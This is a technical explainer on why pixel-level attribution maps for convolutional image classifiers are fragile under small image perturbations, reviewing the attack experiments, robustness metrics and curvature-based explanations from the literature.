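# The fragility of pixel-level attribution maps, and explanations built from intermediate layers

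## Attribution maps and the convolutional networks they explain

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a neural network's output. It is usually drawn as a heatmap, bright where the scores are high. A doctor whose software labels a tissue sample malignant could use one to find the part of the sample that led to the label. But the map often changes even when nothing important in the image has, which makes it less reliable for this purpose. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took a photograph that a network correctly classified as a trailer truck and altered its colour values by at most 8 on a scale that runs to 255, too little for a person to notice. The network still classified the picture as a trailer truck, but the high scores moved to a cloud above the truck. This happened with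 each of the three attribution methods they tried.

Another complaint about these maps is that many are speckled, with high scores on pixels that look randomly chosen. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) conceded in *SmoothGrad* that nobody can tell in advance whether the speckle reflects how the network really classifies or has some more superficial cause. One proposed way around both problems is to explain the decision through the network's intermediate layers instead of the input pixels. Judging that proposal requires knowing roughly what the layers compute.

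### From pixels to a label

A colour image is three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across these grids. In an example from *Image Classification with CNNs*, lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), the image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, and a filter covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels through all three. At each position the network multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 numbers beneath them, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The filter fits in 28 by 28 positions, so it produces a 28-by-28 grid of activations, called its feature map. Six filters produce six feature maps, which become the next layer's input channels.

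Training sets the filters' weights. First-layer filters often end up matching oriented edges or pairs of opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to match larger structures such as eyes or letters. Because a filter has the same weights at every position, when an object shifts in the image, the filter's response to it shifts in the feature map too. The *Convolutional Neural Networks* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning centres its account on this property.

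A non-linear step follows each convolution, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without it, a stack of convolutions would amount to one linear function. Networks also shrink their feature maps through max-pooling or striding. Max-pooling divides a feature map into small windows, typically 2 by 2, and keeps only the largest number in each, so a 224 by 224 map becomes 112 by 112. Striding shrinks the map by moving the filter two or more pixels at a time. An activation in a late layer therefore depends on a wide region of the image, and its position in the feature map shows only roughly where that region is.

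The last layer outputs one number per class, the logit, written $S_c$ for class $c$. The label is the class with the largest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Attribution methods usually explain a class's logit rather than its probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits to synthesise images typical of a class, because a probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes have fallen. A logit can also change substantially without changing the predicted class, so two images with the same predicted label can have quite different outputs.

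According to Li and colleagues, transformers, a different kind of network, took over computer vision in 2021. Convolutional networks are still widely used, and the experiments that first showed that attribution maps are fragile were run on them.

### Methods that score pixels

An attribution method takes a network and an image and returns a score for each number in the input. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are as many unknown scores as input numbers but only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Each method adds a requirement that picks out one set, and different methods use different definitions of what it means for an input to matter.

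The input gradient takes it to mean sensitivity. It is the rate at which the logit changes as each pixel value $x_i$ changes:

$$w_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues justified the gradient map as a local approximation. Close to the given image, the network behaves much like a linear function with the derivatives $w_i$ as its weights, and in a linear function, pixels with large weights are influential. One backward pass computes all the derivatives by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the logit down to the pixels. A ReLU passes the derivative back only where its input was positive, and a max-pooling window passes the whole derivative to the position that held the largest number. Guided backpropagation, a later variant, also discards negative derivatives at each ReLU. Simonyan and colleagues scored each colour pixel by the largest absolute value across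 its three channels.

Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, giving $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. This product is closer to the pixel's contribution to the score than to the score's sensitivity to the pixel. For example, if a model computes the logit $S = 3x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 + 0.5$ from three grey pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0, the gradients are 3, −1 and 2, and the products are 0.6, −0.9 and 0.

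| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The logit is 0.2. By absolute size, the gradient ranks pixel 1 first and pixel 2 last, whereas input times gradient ranks pixel 2 first and pixel 3 last. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things: pixel 1 would move the logit most for a given change in pixel value, while pixel 2 moved the logit furthest from its value for an all-black image. Pixel 3 is black, with a value of zero, so input times gradient scores it zero however large its weight. Smilkov and colleagues illustrate the same defect with a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background and a map that can never highlight the ball. Because the model is linear, the gradient column would be identical for every other image.

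Real networks bend, and then the gradient at a single point can mislead in another way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although the input plainly made the difference between an output of 0 and an output of 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a reference image $x'$, often plain black, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual image:

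$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero on the second half. The integral is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the reference, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations. With a black reference, the method gives black pixels a score of zero, as input times gradient does, and for a linear model the two methods give the same map. A different reference gives a different map, so choosing the reference is part of defining what the map explains.

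SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps $M_c$ of many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad because they had seen the derivative at a single pixel change sharply between images that looked the same. They found the clearest maps with a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little gain beyond 50 copies. They judged clarity by eye, since there was no correct map to compare with. Noise of 10 per cent on a 255-step scale has a standard deviation of about 25, three times the largest change in the truck photograph, so a SmoothGrad map describes a fairly wide neighbourhood of the image as much as the image itself.

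DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), compares every activation with its value on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels, so that the scores sum to the change in the output. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weighted by gradients, without going back to the pixels. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as baselines for a new method.

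### Spatial frequency

Speckle and edges both contain high spatial frequencies, a property that the word "noisy" does not capture. Suppose an image 224 pixels wide is filled with alternating black and white vertical stripes, each 28 pixels wide. One black stripe and one white stripe make a cycle of 56 pixels, so the pattern has a spatial frequency of four cycles per image. With stripes one pixel wide, the frequency is 112 cycles per image, the highest possible at this width.

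We can blur a patch of each image by replacing every pixel with the average of the eight pixels around it in its row. The one-pixel stripes turn an even grey, because any eight neighbours include four black and four white. The wide stripes remain, but their borders soften. Blurring removes high frequencies and keeps low ones, and a sharp edge, even the edge of a large object, is partly made of high frequencies. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) observed in *RISE* that a good network copes well with a small blurred region by using the surroundings and the low-frequency information left inside it.

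An attribution map is also a grid of numbers, so it has its own spatial frequencies. Isolated bright pixels and thin outlines add a lot of high-frequency content, while a broad, smooth bright region over the object adds very little.

### Measures of change and of faithfulness

To say that a map has changed a great deal, one needs a number. Spearman's rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, $R(A)$ and $R(B)$:

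$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(R(A), R(B)\big)}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. In the three-pixel model, the gradient ranks the pixels 1, 3, 2 by absolute size and input times gradient ranks them 2, 1, 3, for a correlation of −0.5. The measure weights every pixel equally, including the thousands in a real map whose scores are close to zero and whose order hardly matters. A low value is also hard to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that random noise minimizes the expected correlation between two maps, provided they are not expected to be negatively correlated. A correlation near zero may therefore mean that the highlight has moved to another object, or only that the map has turned into noise.

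Top-k overlap ignores the unimportant pixels. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels before the change and $T_k$ the set after it, the overlap is

$$\frac{|S_k \cap T_k|}{k}$$

With $k$ = 1000 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, two unrelated maps would share about 2 per cent of their top pixels. The measure's weakness is that it is strict about position. If an attribution map consists of one-pixel stripes and shifts sideways by one pixel, the bright and dark stripes swap places. The overlap drops to zero and the rank correlation turns negative, although a viewer sees the same grey texture as before. With 28-pixel stripes, the same shift leaves 27 of every 28 bright pixels where they were. A small shift therefore lowers the score most for maps with high spatial frequency. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) found this in practice in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*.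 For one flower photograph under attack, the top-1000 overlap of integrated gradients was 0.14. When they also counted pixels that had a match within two pixels in each direction, the overlap rose to 0.40 or 0.62, depending on which of the two maps they searched for matches.

Both measures also ignore the size of the scores. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) instead treats the two lists of scores as vectors and compares their directions, which depend on the proportions between pixels but not on the map's overall brightness. Ghorbani and colleagues measured how far the map's centre of mass moved, and found that this agreed best with how much people thought the map had changed.

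A method that returned the same map for every image would pass all these tests, so stability has to be judged together with faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the network uses. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores for faithfulness. Deletion blanks out pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should give a large area.

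The deletion and insertion scores both depend on artificially altered images. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that a network's output may drop on such an image simply because the network saw nothing similar in training. Removing pixels can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain canvas, which a network may classify as a balloon, and they start insertion from a blurred image to reduce this effect. They also note that masking pixels independently of one another can change the network's confidence sharply, which suggests that a speckled map may earn a good deletion score partly because deleting scattered pixels makes the image grainy. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharper maps and insertion favours more spread-out ones, so the ranking of a fine-grained pixel map and a smooth map from a late layer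 can depend on which score is used, even if neither map reflects the network better than the other.

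## What fragility means and the experiment that showed it

Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation fragile if someone can make a second image that looks the same to a person and gets the same predicted label, but has a substantially different explanation. They wrote the search for such an image as an optimisation problem. If $I(x)$ is the explanation of the image $x$, and $\delta$ is a change to the image, the problem is

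$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

$D$ is any measure of how much two explanations differ, such as the number of pixels that drop out of the top $k$. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. The trailer-truck example uses a limit of $\epsilon = 8$, so all of the roughly 155,000 colour values in a 227 by 227 pixel image can change at once, each by up to 8. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map's scores by their sum before comparing maps, so a map that has only become fainter does not count as changed.

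The definition concerns the worst case, so one bad $\delta$ is enough to show that an explanation is fragile. Failing to find one is only weak evidence of stability, because a better search might succeed. To prove stability, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) guarantees that no change within a certain radius can alter its certified maps, where the radius limits the overall length of $\delta$ instead of its largest entry. The meaning of "substantially different" depends on the choice of $D$, and much of the later dispute is about that choice.

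### Misclassification, speckle and unfaithfulness

A better-known weakness of neural networks is that an imperceptible change to an image can make them mislabel it, whereas an attack on the explanation must leave the label unchanged. In *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, Chang and Lipson (2019) describe an attack on the label as pushing the image across a decision boundary, the border between the regions of two classes, while an attack on the explanation moves the image along the border without crossing it. For 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the gradient map fastest and the direction that changes the class score fastest. They describe the two directions as orthogonal (at right angles), so someone who watches only the labels and scores may see nothing wrong.

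Speckle can be seen in a single map, but fragility is how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. A linear classifier's gradient map may be speckled, but it is not fragile because it is the same for every input. A smooth map can be fragile if a small change to the image moves its bright region from the truck to the cloud. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) lists visual clutter and sensitivity to perturbation as separate failings of gradient-based maps.

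Fragility is also different from unfaithfulness. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sensitivity, or how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, from faithfulness, and both from plausibility, or how convincing the map looks to a person. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods and found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable but had the lowest fidelity, the paper's measure of faithfulness. Integrated gradients and input times gradient were less stable but had higher fidelity. Part of the difference in fidelity may come from the measure itself, which is the correlation between the summed scores of a set of pixels and the drop in the logit after blanking out those pixels. This suits methods that estimate each pixel's contribution to the logit, while SmoothGrad estimates the logit's sensitivity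 to each pixel.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* reports an extreme case. Replacing the ReLUs in an already trained network with a smoother function reduced the measured sensitivity of its gradient maps to 0.00, but the network's accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes.

### How the attacks search for an image

Ghorbani and colleagues ran their main experiment on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomly selected 512 images that the network classified correctly. They also trained their own network on CIFAR-10, where it reached 73 per cent accuracy. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on both networks, with an average image as the reference for the last two methods.

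They built three attacks, which differ only in what they try to maximise. Write $S_k$ for the $k$ highest-scoring pixels of the original map, $A$ for a region that the attacker has picked, and $C(x)$ for the map's centre of mass, the average position of all pixels weighted by their scores. For an altered version $x$ of the original image $x_0$, the quantities are

$$D_{\text{top-}k} = -\sum_{i \in S_k} I(x)_i \qquad D_{\text{center}} = \|C(x) - C(x_0)\|_2 \qquad D_{\text{target}} = \sum_{i \in A} I(x)_i$$

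The top-k attack reduces the share of the total score held by the originally most important pixels, regardless of where the lost share goes. The mass-center attack moves the centre of mass as far as possible from its starting point. The targeted attack increases the share held by the region $A$, which was the cloud in the trailer-truck example.

Each attack takes 300 small steps:

$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + 0.5 \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D\big)$$

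At each step, the program computes whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase $D$, and moves the value by 0.5 in that direction. It then limits each value's total change from the original to $\epsilon$. At the end, it keeps the image with the largest $D$ among those that still get the original label. A value can reach the limit of 8 in 16 steps, so most of the 300 steps go into finding a better combination of changes.

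The map is already a derivative, so the attack needs a second derivative. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists and can't guide the search. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a similar function with a rounded corner, during the search. They then tested the finished images on the original network.

The baseline was to add or subtract $\epsilon$ at random at each pixel, with no search. Random changes like these are closer to what an ordinary noisy camera might produce, whereas an attack shows what an adversary could do, or what could happen with very bad luck.

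### What happened to the maps

Even random changes with $\epsilon = 8$ disrupted the rankings so much that, on average, less than 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The top-k and mass-center attacks disrupted the rankings far more, and by about the same amount as each other, on both top-1000 overlap and rank correlation. The mass-center attack caused the largest visible change in the maps. In an example that Chang and Lipson retell, the high scores for a monarch butterfly moved from the pattern on its wings to some green leaves in the background. The network's label never changed in these experiments, and its confidence did not change significantly.

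The targeted attack has no average result, because every image needs its own target region. The trailer truck example therefore shows that someone can make a map highlight a chosen object, but not how often this succeeds.

Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb on both sets of images. That ranking may not hold for other networks or for unoptimised changes. Kamath and colleagues applied random changes to about 500 ImageNet images and tested the methods on ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network. Integrated gradients, which had best withstood attack on SqueezeNet, did worst here, with a top-k overlap of 0.26, compared with 0.29 for DeepLIFT and 0.38 for the plain gradient.

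CIFAR-10 maps were less fragile than ImageNet maps. Ghorbani and colleagues take this as support for their view that fragility grows with the number of input values, a view they derive from the network's curvature. The comparison is weak evidence because the network and the overlap measure changed along with the images. On CIFAR-10 they counted the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 10 per cent of their top pixels by chance, compared with 2 per cent on ImageNet.

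### Whether overlap overstates the damage

Ghorbani and colleagues observed that the random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, even though the overlap was below 30 per cent. The changes mainly disturbed local pockets of high scores.

Kamath and colleagues measured how much of the damage was local in this way. They repeated the attacks with integrated gradients on SqueezeNet and ImageNet, and scored them by exact overlap and by the tolerant version, which here accepted a match within three pixels in each direction (a 7 by 7 pixel window).

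| Change to the image | Exact overlap | New top pixels with an old one nearby | Old top pixels with a new one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Mass-center attack | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Most of the apparent damage from random changes disappears when near misses count as matches, but the damage from the attacks does not. Kamath and colleagues conclude that fragility is "an effect of using fragile robustness metrics", but their numbers support this only for the random changes. After the top-k attack, more than two thirds of the original top pixels had no new top pixel near them.

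The tolerant scores also need their own baseline. If two unrelated maps each had 1,000 top pixels scattered at random over a 227-by-227 image, about 62 per cent of the pixels in one set would have a pixel from the other within the 7-by-7 window by chance. The score of 0.85 for random changes is above that level, but by less than it first seems. The scores of around 0.3 after the top-k attack are well below it, which suggests that the top pixels form clusters and that the clusters have moved.

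With too much tolerance, the measure barely distinguishes an attack from random changes. Kamath and colleagues also propose picking top pixels that are spaced apart, so that they cover several parts of the object. On flower photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, combining this spacing with a 5-by-5 window gave an average score of 0.95 after the top-k attack and 0.97 after random changes, while exact overlap was 0.18 and 0.82. The first two scores are so close because 1,000 well-spaced windows of 25 pixels each can cover almost all of the image's 16,384 pixels, so nearly any pixel counts as a match.

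The choice of $D$ also complicates the attack. The top-k attack lowers the scores of particular pixels, whereas finding the worst case under a tolerant measure requires an attack that optimises that measure. Kamath and colleagues tried this and, surprisingly, got a weaker attack even by the tolerant measure. They infer that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas. But one failed search does not prove stability, so the tolerant scores in the table are best read as optimistic.

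Kamath and colleagues also showed participants a flower photograph with two integrated-gradients maps, one for the original and one for an altered copy, without saying which was which, and asked whether each map explained the image well. They counted an answer as agreeing with exact overlap only if the participant found that the original map alone explained the image. Of the counted answers, 30 and 19 per cent agreed with exact overlap for two attacked photographs, and 6 per cent did for a randomly changed one. The rest counted in favour of the tolerant measure.

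This way of counting is generous to the tolerant measure because it counts in its favor the answer that both maps explain the image well but are dissimilar. People who gave that answer had noticed that the explanation changed. In the survey, people often found an attacked map as acceptable as the original. This finding is about plausibility, and it could make the problem worse, since a misleading map that looks acceptable is harder to catch.

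The displacement of the centre of mass avoids the problem with one-pixel shifts, because shifting the whole map slightly moves its centre only slightly. But the displacement can be large even when no new highlight has appeared. If a highlight near column 40 of a 224-pixel-wide image is replaced by noise spread evenly across the map, the centre of mass moves about 70 pixels towards the middle.

### Evidence that does not depend on pixel overlap

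Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction with a list of training images rather than a map of pixels. Influence functions score each training image by how much the network's loss on a given test image would change if that training image counted for more in training. They used Inception v3, a larger convolutional network, retrained only its last layer on 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers, and reached 97.5 per cent accuracy. Their attack took a single step that lowered the influence of the three most influential training images.

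With $\epsilon = 8$, on average only 2 of the 5 most influential training images remained in the top 5 after the attack. The new ranking of the whole training set was essentially uncorrelated with the original. Random changes had a much milder effect, with a rank correlation still around 0.8 at a size of about 10. In one example, the most influential images for a picture of a sunflower changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower. Those two explanations would differ even under a measure that tolerated small shifts.

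Stronger evidence about pixel maps comes from Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Instead of pushing the map away from its original form, they pulled it towards a complete map of their choice. Writing $g(x)$ for all of the network's outputs and $h^t$ for the target map, they searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

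The first term brings the explanation $h(x')$ close to the target. The second keeps every output close to its original value, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. This method gave a picture of a dog the explanation map of a cat, and in another case produced a map that read "this explanation was manipulated".

They ran the procedure on VGG-16 with 100 images for each of six attribution methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets on three similarity measures, and results were comparable on three other network architectures. The predicted label stayed the same for every image, and the output vector typically changed by about a thousandth. Small local shifts, which can lower top-k overlap, cannot explain this result because the map has taken on the shape of a different object.

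Kiourti and colleagues object to the original definition because two images can share a label but get different outputs, and different explanations may then be appropriate. They therefore also require the logit of the predicted class to differ by no more than a fixed amount. This objection does not apply to the results of Dombrowski and colleagues for the methods they tested, because the whole output stayed nearly constant while the map changed completely.

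### A fragile network or a broken method

Ghorbani and colleagues explicitly say they do not conclude that the attribution methods are faulty. A gradient map shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel at one particular image. The attack changes the image, so the new map shows the sensitivity at a different image. Both maps can be correct. If they are, they look different because the network's sensitivity changed between the two images, which means the network itself is fragile.

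For the plain gradient this is hard to dispute, since the map is by definition the derivative at that point. But that does not make the map useful. If the sensitivities are highest in one part of the doctor's tissue sample, and in a different part of a copy that looks identical, then sensitivity at a single point is a poor explanation of what led to the label, even though the method computed it correctly.

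Kiourti and colleagues tried to measure the two sources of fragility separately. For each image, they trained a generator to produce lookalikes with similar logits, and measured how much each method's map varied among them. They did this for pairs of networks, one well trained and one stopped after one or two passes through the training data. An older measure, which compares a map with those of nearby training images, ranked integrated gradients last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the poorly trained one. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks, which Kiourti and colleagues take as a sign that it isolates the method's share of the fragility.

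That conclusion goes further than the evidence. They allowed the logit to differ by up to 5, and with the other logits fixed, a shift of 5 multiplies or divides the odds of the class by about 150. They also measured the distance between two sets of scores without adjusting for the size of the scores, so a method that produces larger scores can look less robust on every network, and this alone could produce a consistent ranking.

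A simpler test is to keep the method fixed and change the network. Using flower photographs, Kamath and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images altered to make it fail. After the top-k attack, the overlap for integrated gradients was 0.18 with ordinary training and 0.59 with adversarial training. Adversarial training did not help the plain gradient on ImageNet, where the overlap after random changes was only 0.17 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, against 0.38 for the ordinary one.

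Even the learning rate, the size of the steps a network takes in training, can affect how fragile its attribution maps are. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, training a ResNet-50 with larger steps reduced the average sensitivity of its gradient maps to attack from 0.61 to 0.10, on a scale that runs to about 2, while accuracy rose from 77 to 83 per cent. The sensitivities varied widely around both averages. The attribution method and the architecture were the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from what the network learned.

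## Why a small change of the image can move the gradient

The fragility of a gradient map depends on the curvature of the function the network has learned, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes.

With a single input, curvature is the ordinary second derivative. If the slope at $x$ is $f'(x)$, the slope a short distance $\delta$ away is about $f'(x) + f''(x)\,\delta$. An image has many inputs, and changing one colour value can alter the derivative with respect to any other. The second derivatives therefore form a matrix, the Hessian, with entries $H_{ij} = \partial^2 S/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$, where $S$ is the logit of the predicted class. To first order, the gradient changes by the Hessian times the change in the image:

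$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

For colour value $i$, the right-hand side is the sum of $H_{ij}\delta_j$ over every colour value $j$. Each term may be tiny, but the sum has 150,528 terms for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and an attacker can choose the sign of each $\delta_j$ so that the terms don't cancel. In a linear model every entry of $H$ is zero, so the gradient map never changes.

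### How tiny changes add up

Ghorbani and colleagues worked through a very small model with curvature. It passes a weighted sum of the colour values through a curved function $g$:

$$S = g(w \cdot x), \qquad \nabla S = g'(w \cdot x)\,w, \qquad H = g''(w \cdot x)\,w w^\top$$

Dividing the change in the gradient by the gradient itself gives the relative change in the score of colour value $i$:

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = (w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

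The attacker makes $w \cdot \delta$ as large as possible by raising every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. Then $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose that the $d$ weights all have the same size and that $w$ has length one. Each weight is then $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, and

$$w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sqrt{d}$$

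If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit in the trailer-truck example is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Then $w \cdot \delta$ is about 12 for a 224 by 224 colour image and about 1.7 for a 32 by 32 one. Ghorbani and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that fragility grows with image size.

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel, and $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about 0.03 for an image of any size. Attacks therefore do more damage than random changes in the model, as they do in the experiments, but the difference is larger in the model. This is probably because a real Hessian has strong curvature in many directions, and a random change lies partly along some of them.

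The growth with image size also depends on a questionable assumption. Ghorbani and colleagues take $g'$ and $g''$ to be independent of the number of inputs, because preprocessing and training keep the lengths of $x$ and $w$ roughly fixed. But if preprocessing scales every image to the same length, it scales the attacker's change too. A change of 8/255 in every value of a mid-grey image is about 6 per cent of the image's length, whatever the image's size, so the growth disappears. The growth remains only if pixel values stay in their usual range while $w \cdot x$ stays moderate, for example because positive and negative weights cancel over the smooth parts of a photograph.

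A more serious problem is that the gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so the attack makes the whole map brighter or fainter without changing the relative sizes of its values. Dividing each map by its sum, as in the experiments, makes the maps before and after the attack identical. Ghorbani and colleagues call this model the simplest one susceptible to an attack on the explanation, but it isn't fragile by their measure.

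### Two hidden units can move the map

To move the scores from one object to another, a network needs at least two hidden units with different weights. Write $a_1 = w_1 \cdot x$ and $a_2 = w_2 \cdot x$ for their inputs:

$$S = g(a_1) + g(a_2), \qquad \nabla S = g'(a_1)\,w_1 + g'(a_2)\,w_2$$

The map is now a mixture of two fixed patterns, $w_1$ and $w_2$, in proportions that depend on the image. Suppose that $w_1$ covers the lower half of the image, with a truck, and $w_2$ covers the upper half, with a cloud. Let $g$ be softplus, the rounded version of ReLU:

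$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

$\beta$ sets how sharp the corner is, and here $\beta = 1$. The slope of this function is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. If the truck unit's input is 2 and the cloud unit's is −2, the slopes are 0.88 and 0.12, so the truck's half of the image has 88 per cent of the map's total score. If the truck unit's input then falls by 4 and the cloud unit's rises by 4, the slopes swap and the cloud's half has 88 per cent, while the logit stays at 2.25.

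If the weights are equal in size, this takes a change of less than 4 steps out of 255 in each colour value of a 224 by 224 image. In a 32 by 32 image, even a change of 8 steps shifts each unit's input by only 1.2, and the truck's half keeps 68 per cent of the score. Image size matters for the same reason as in the one-unit model, under the same assumption about scale.

Having several hidden units also explains why an attack can change the map without changing the label. In the one-unit model, the same change to the image most affects both the gradient and the logit. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a network with several hidden units whose weight vectors are at right angles to each other. In that network, the logit rises fastest along a mixture of all the weight vectors, but the gradient changes fastest along one of them. Their derivation shows only that the two directions differ. If 100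 units contribute equally to the gradient, though, the angle between the directions is about 84 degrees, close to the right angle they reported for CIFAR-10 images.

### Flat pieces and sudden jumps

In a ReLU network, every unit is either on or off for a given image. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of the image, so its gradient is constant and its Hessian is zero. For almost every image, the formula $H\delta$ therefore gives a change of zero in the gradient when the image changes slightly.

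When a change switches a unit on or off, the gradient jumps. If the two-unit example used ReLU instead of softplus, the entire map would be in the truck's half before the change and in the cloud's half afterwards. No derivative at the original image would predict this. How far an attacker can move the gradient of a ReLU network depends on how many switching points the attacker can reach and how much the gradient differs on either side of them.

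Softplus connects the two cases. Its second derivative is a bump around zero with a height of $\beta/4$. The area under the bump is 1 for every $\beta$, because the slope rises from 0 to 1. As $\beta$ grows, the bump gets taller and narrower, and in the limit all the curvature is at the corner of the ReLU.

Adding layers can add many of these corners. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied the effect in untrained networks with random weights. The simplest network turns one number into another, with 200 ReLU units in each layer, and the paper reports its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

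Their explanation counts paths. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from the input to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is on, and nothing otherwise. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that, for a typical pair of inputs, half of the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Of the units that are on for the first input, half are then on for the second as well. The fraction of active paths that survive $L$ layers is therefore $1/2^L$. Since the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, and the correlation between the two gradients equals the fraction of paths they share:

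$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\nabla S(x),\, \nabla S(x')\big) = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. It falls more slowly in residual networks, which have skip connections that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Their correlation after $L$ layers is $(3/4)^L$, and if they also use batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. With batch normalisation, a residual network of 100 layers has a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. At 50 layers, the gradients of different images had lost their shared structure in the plain network but kept some of it in the residual one.

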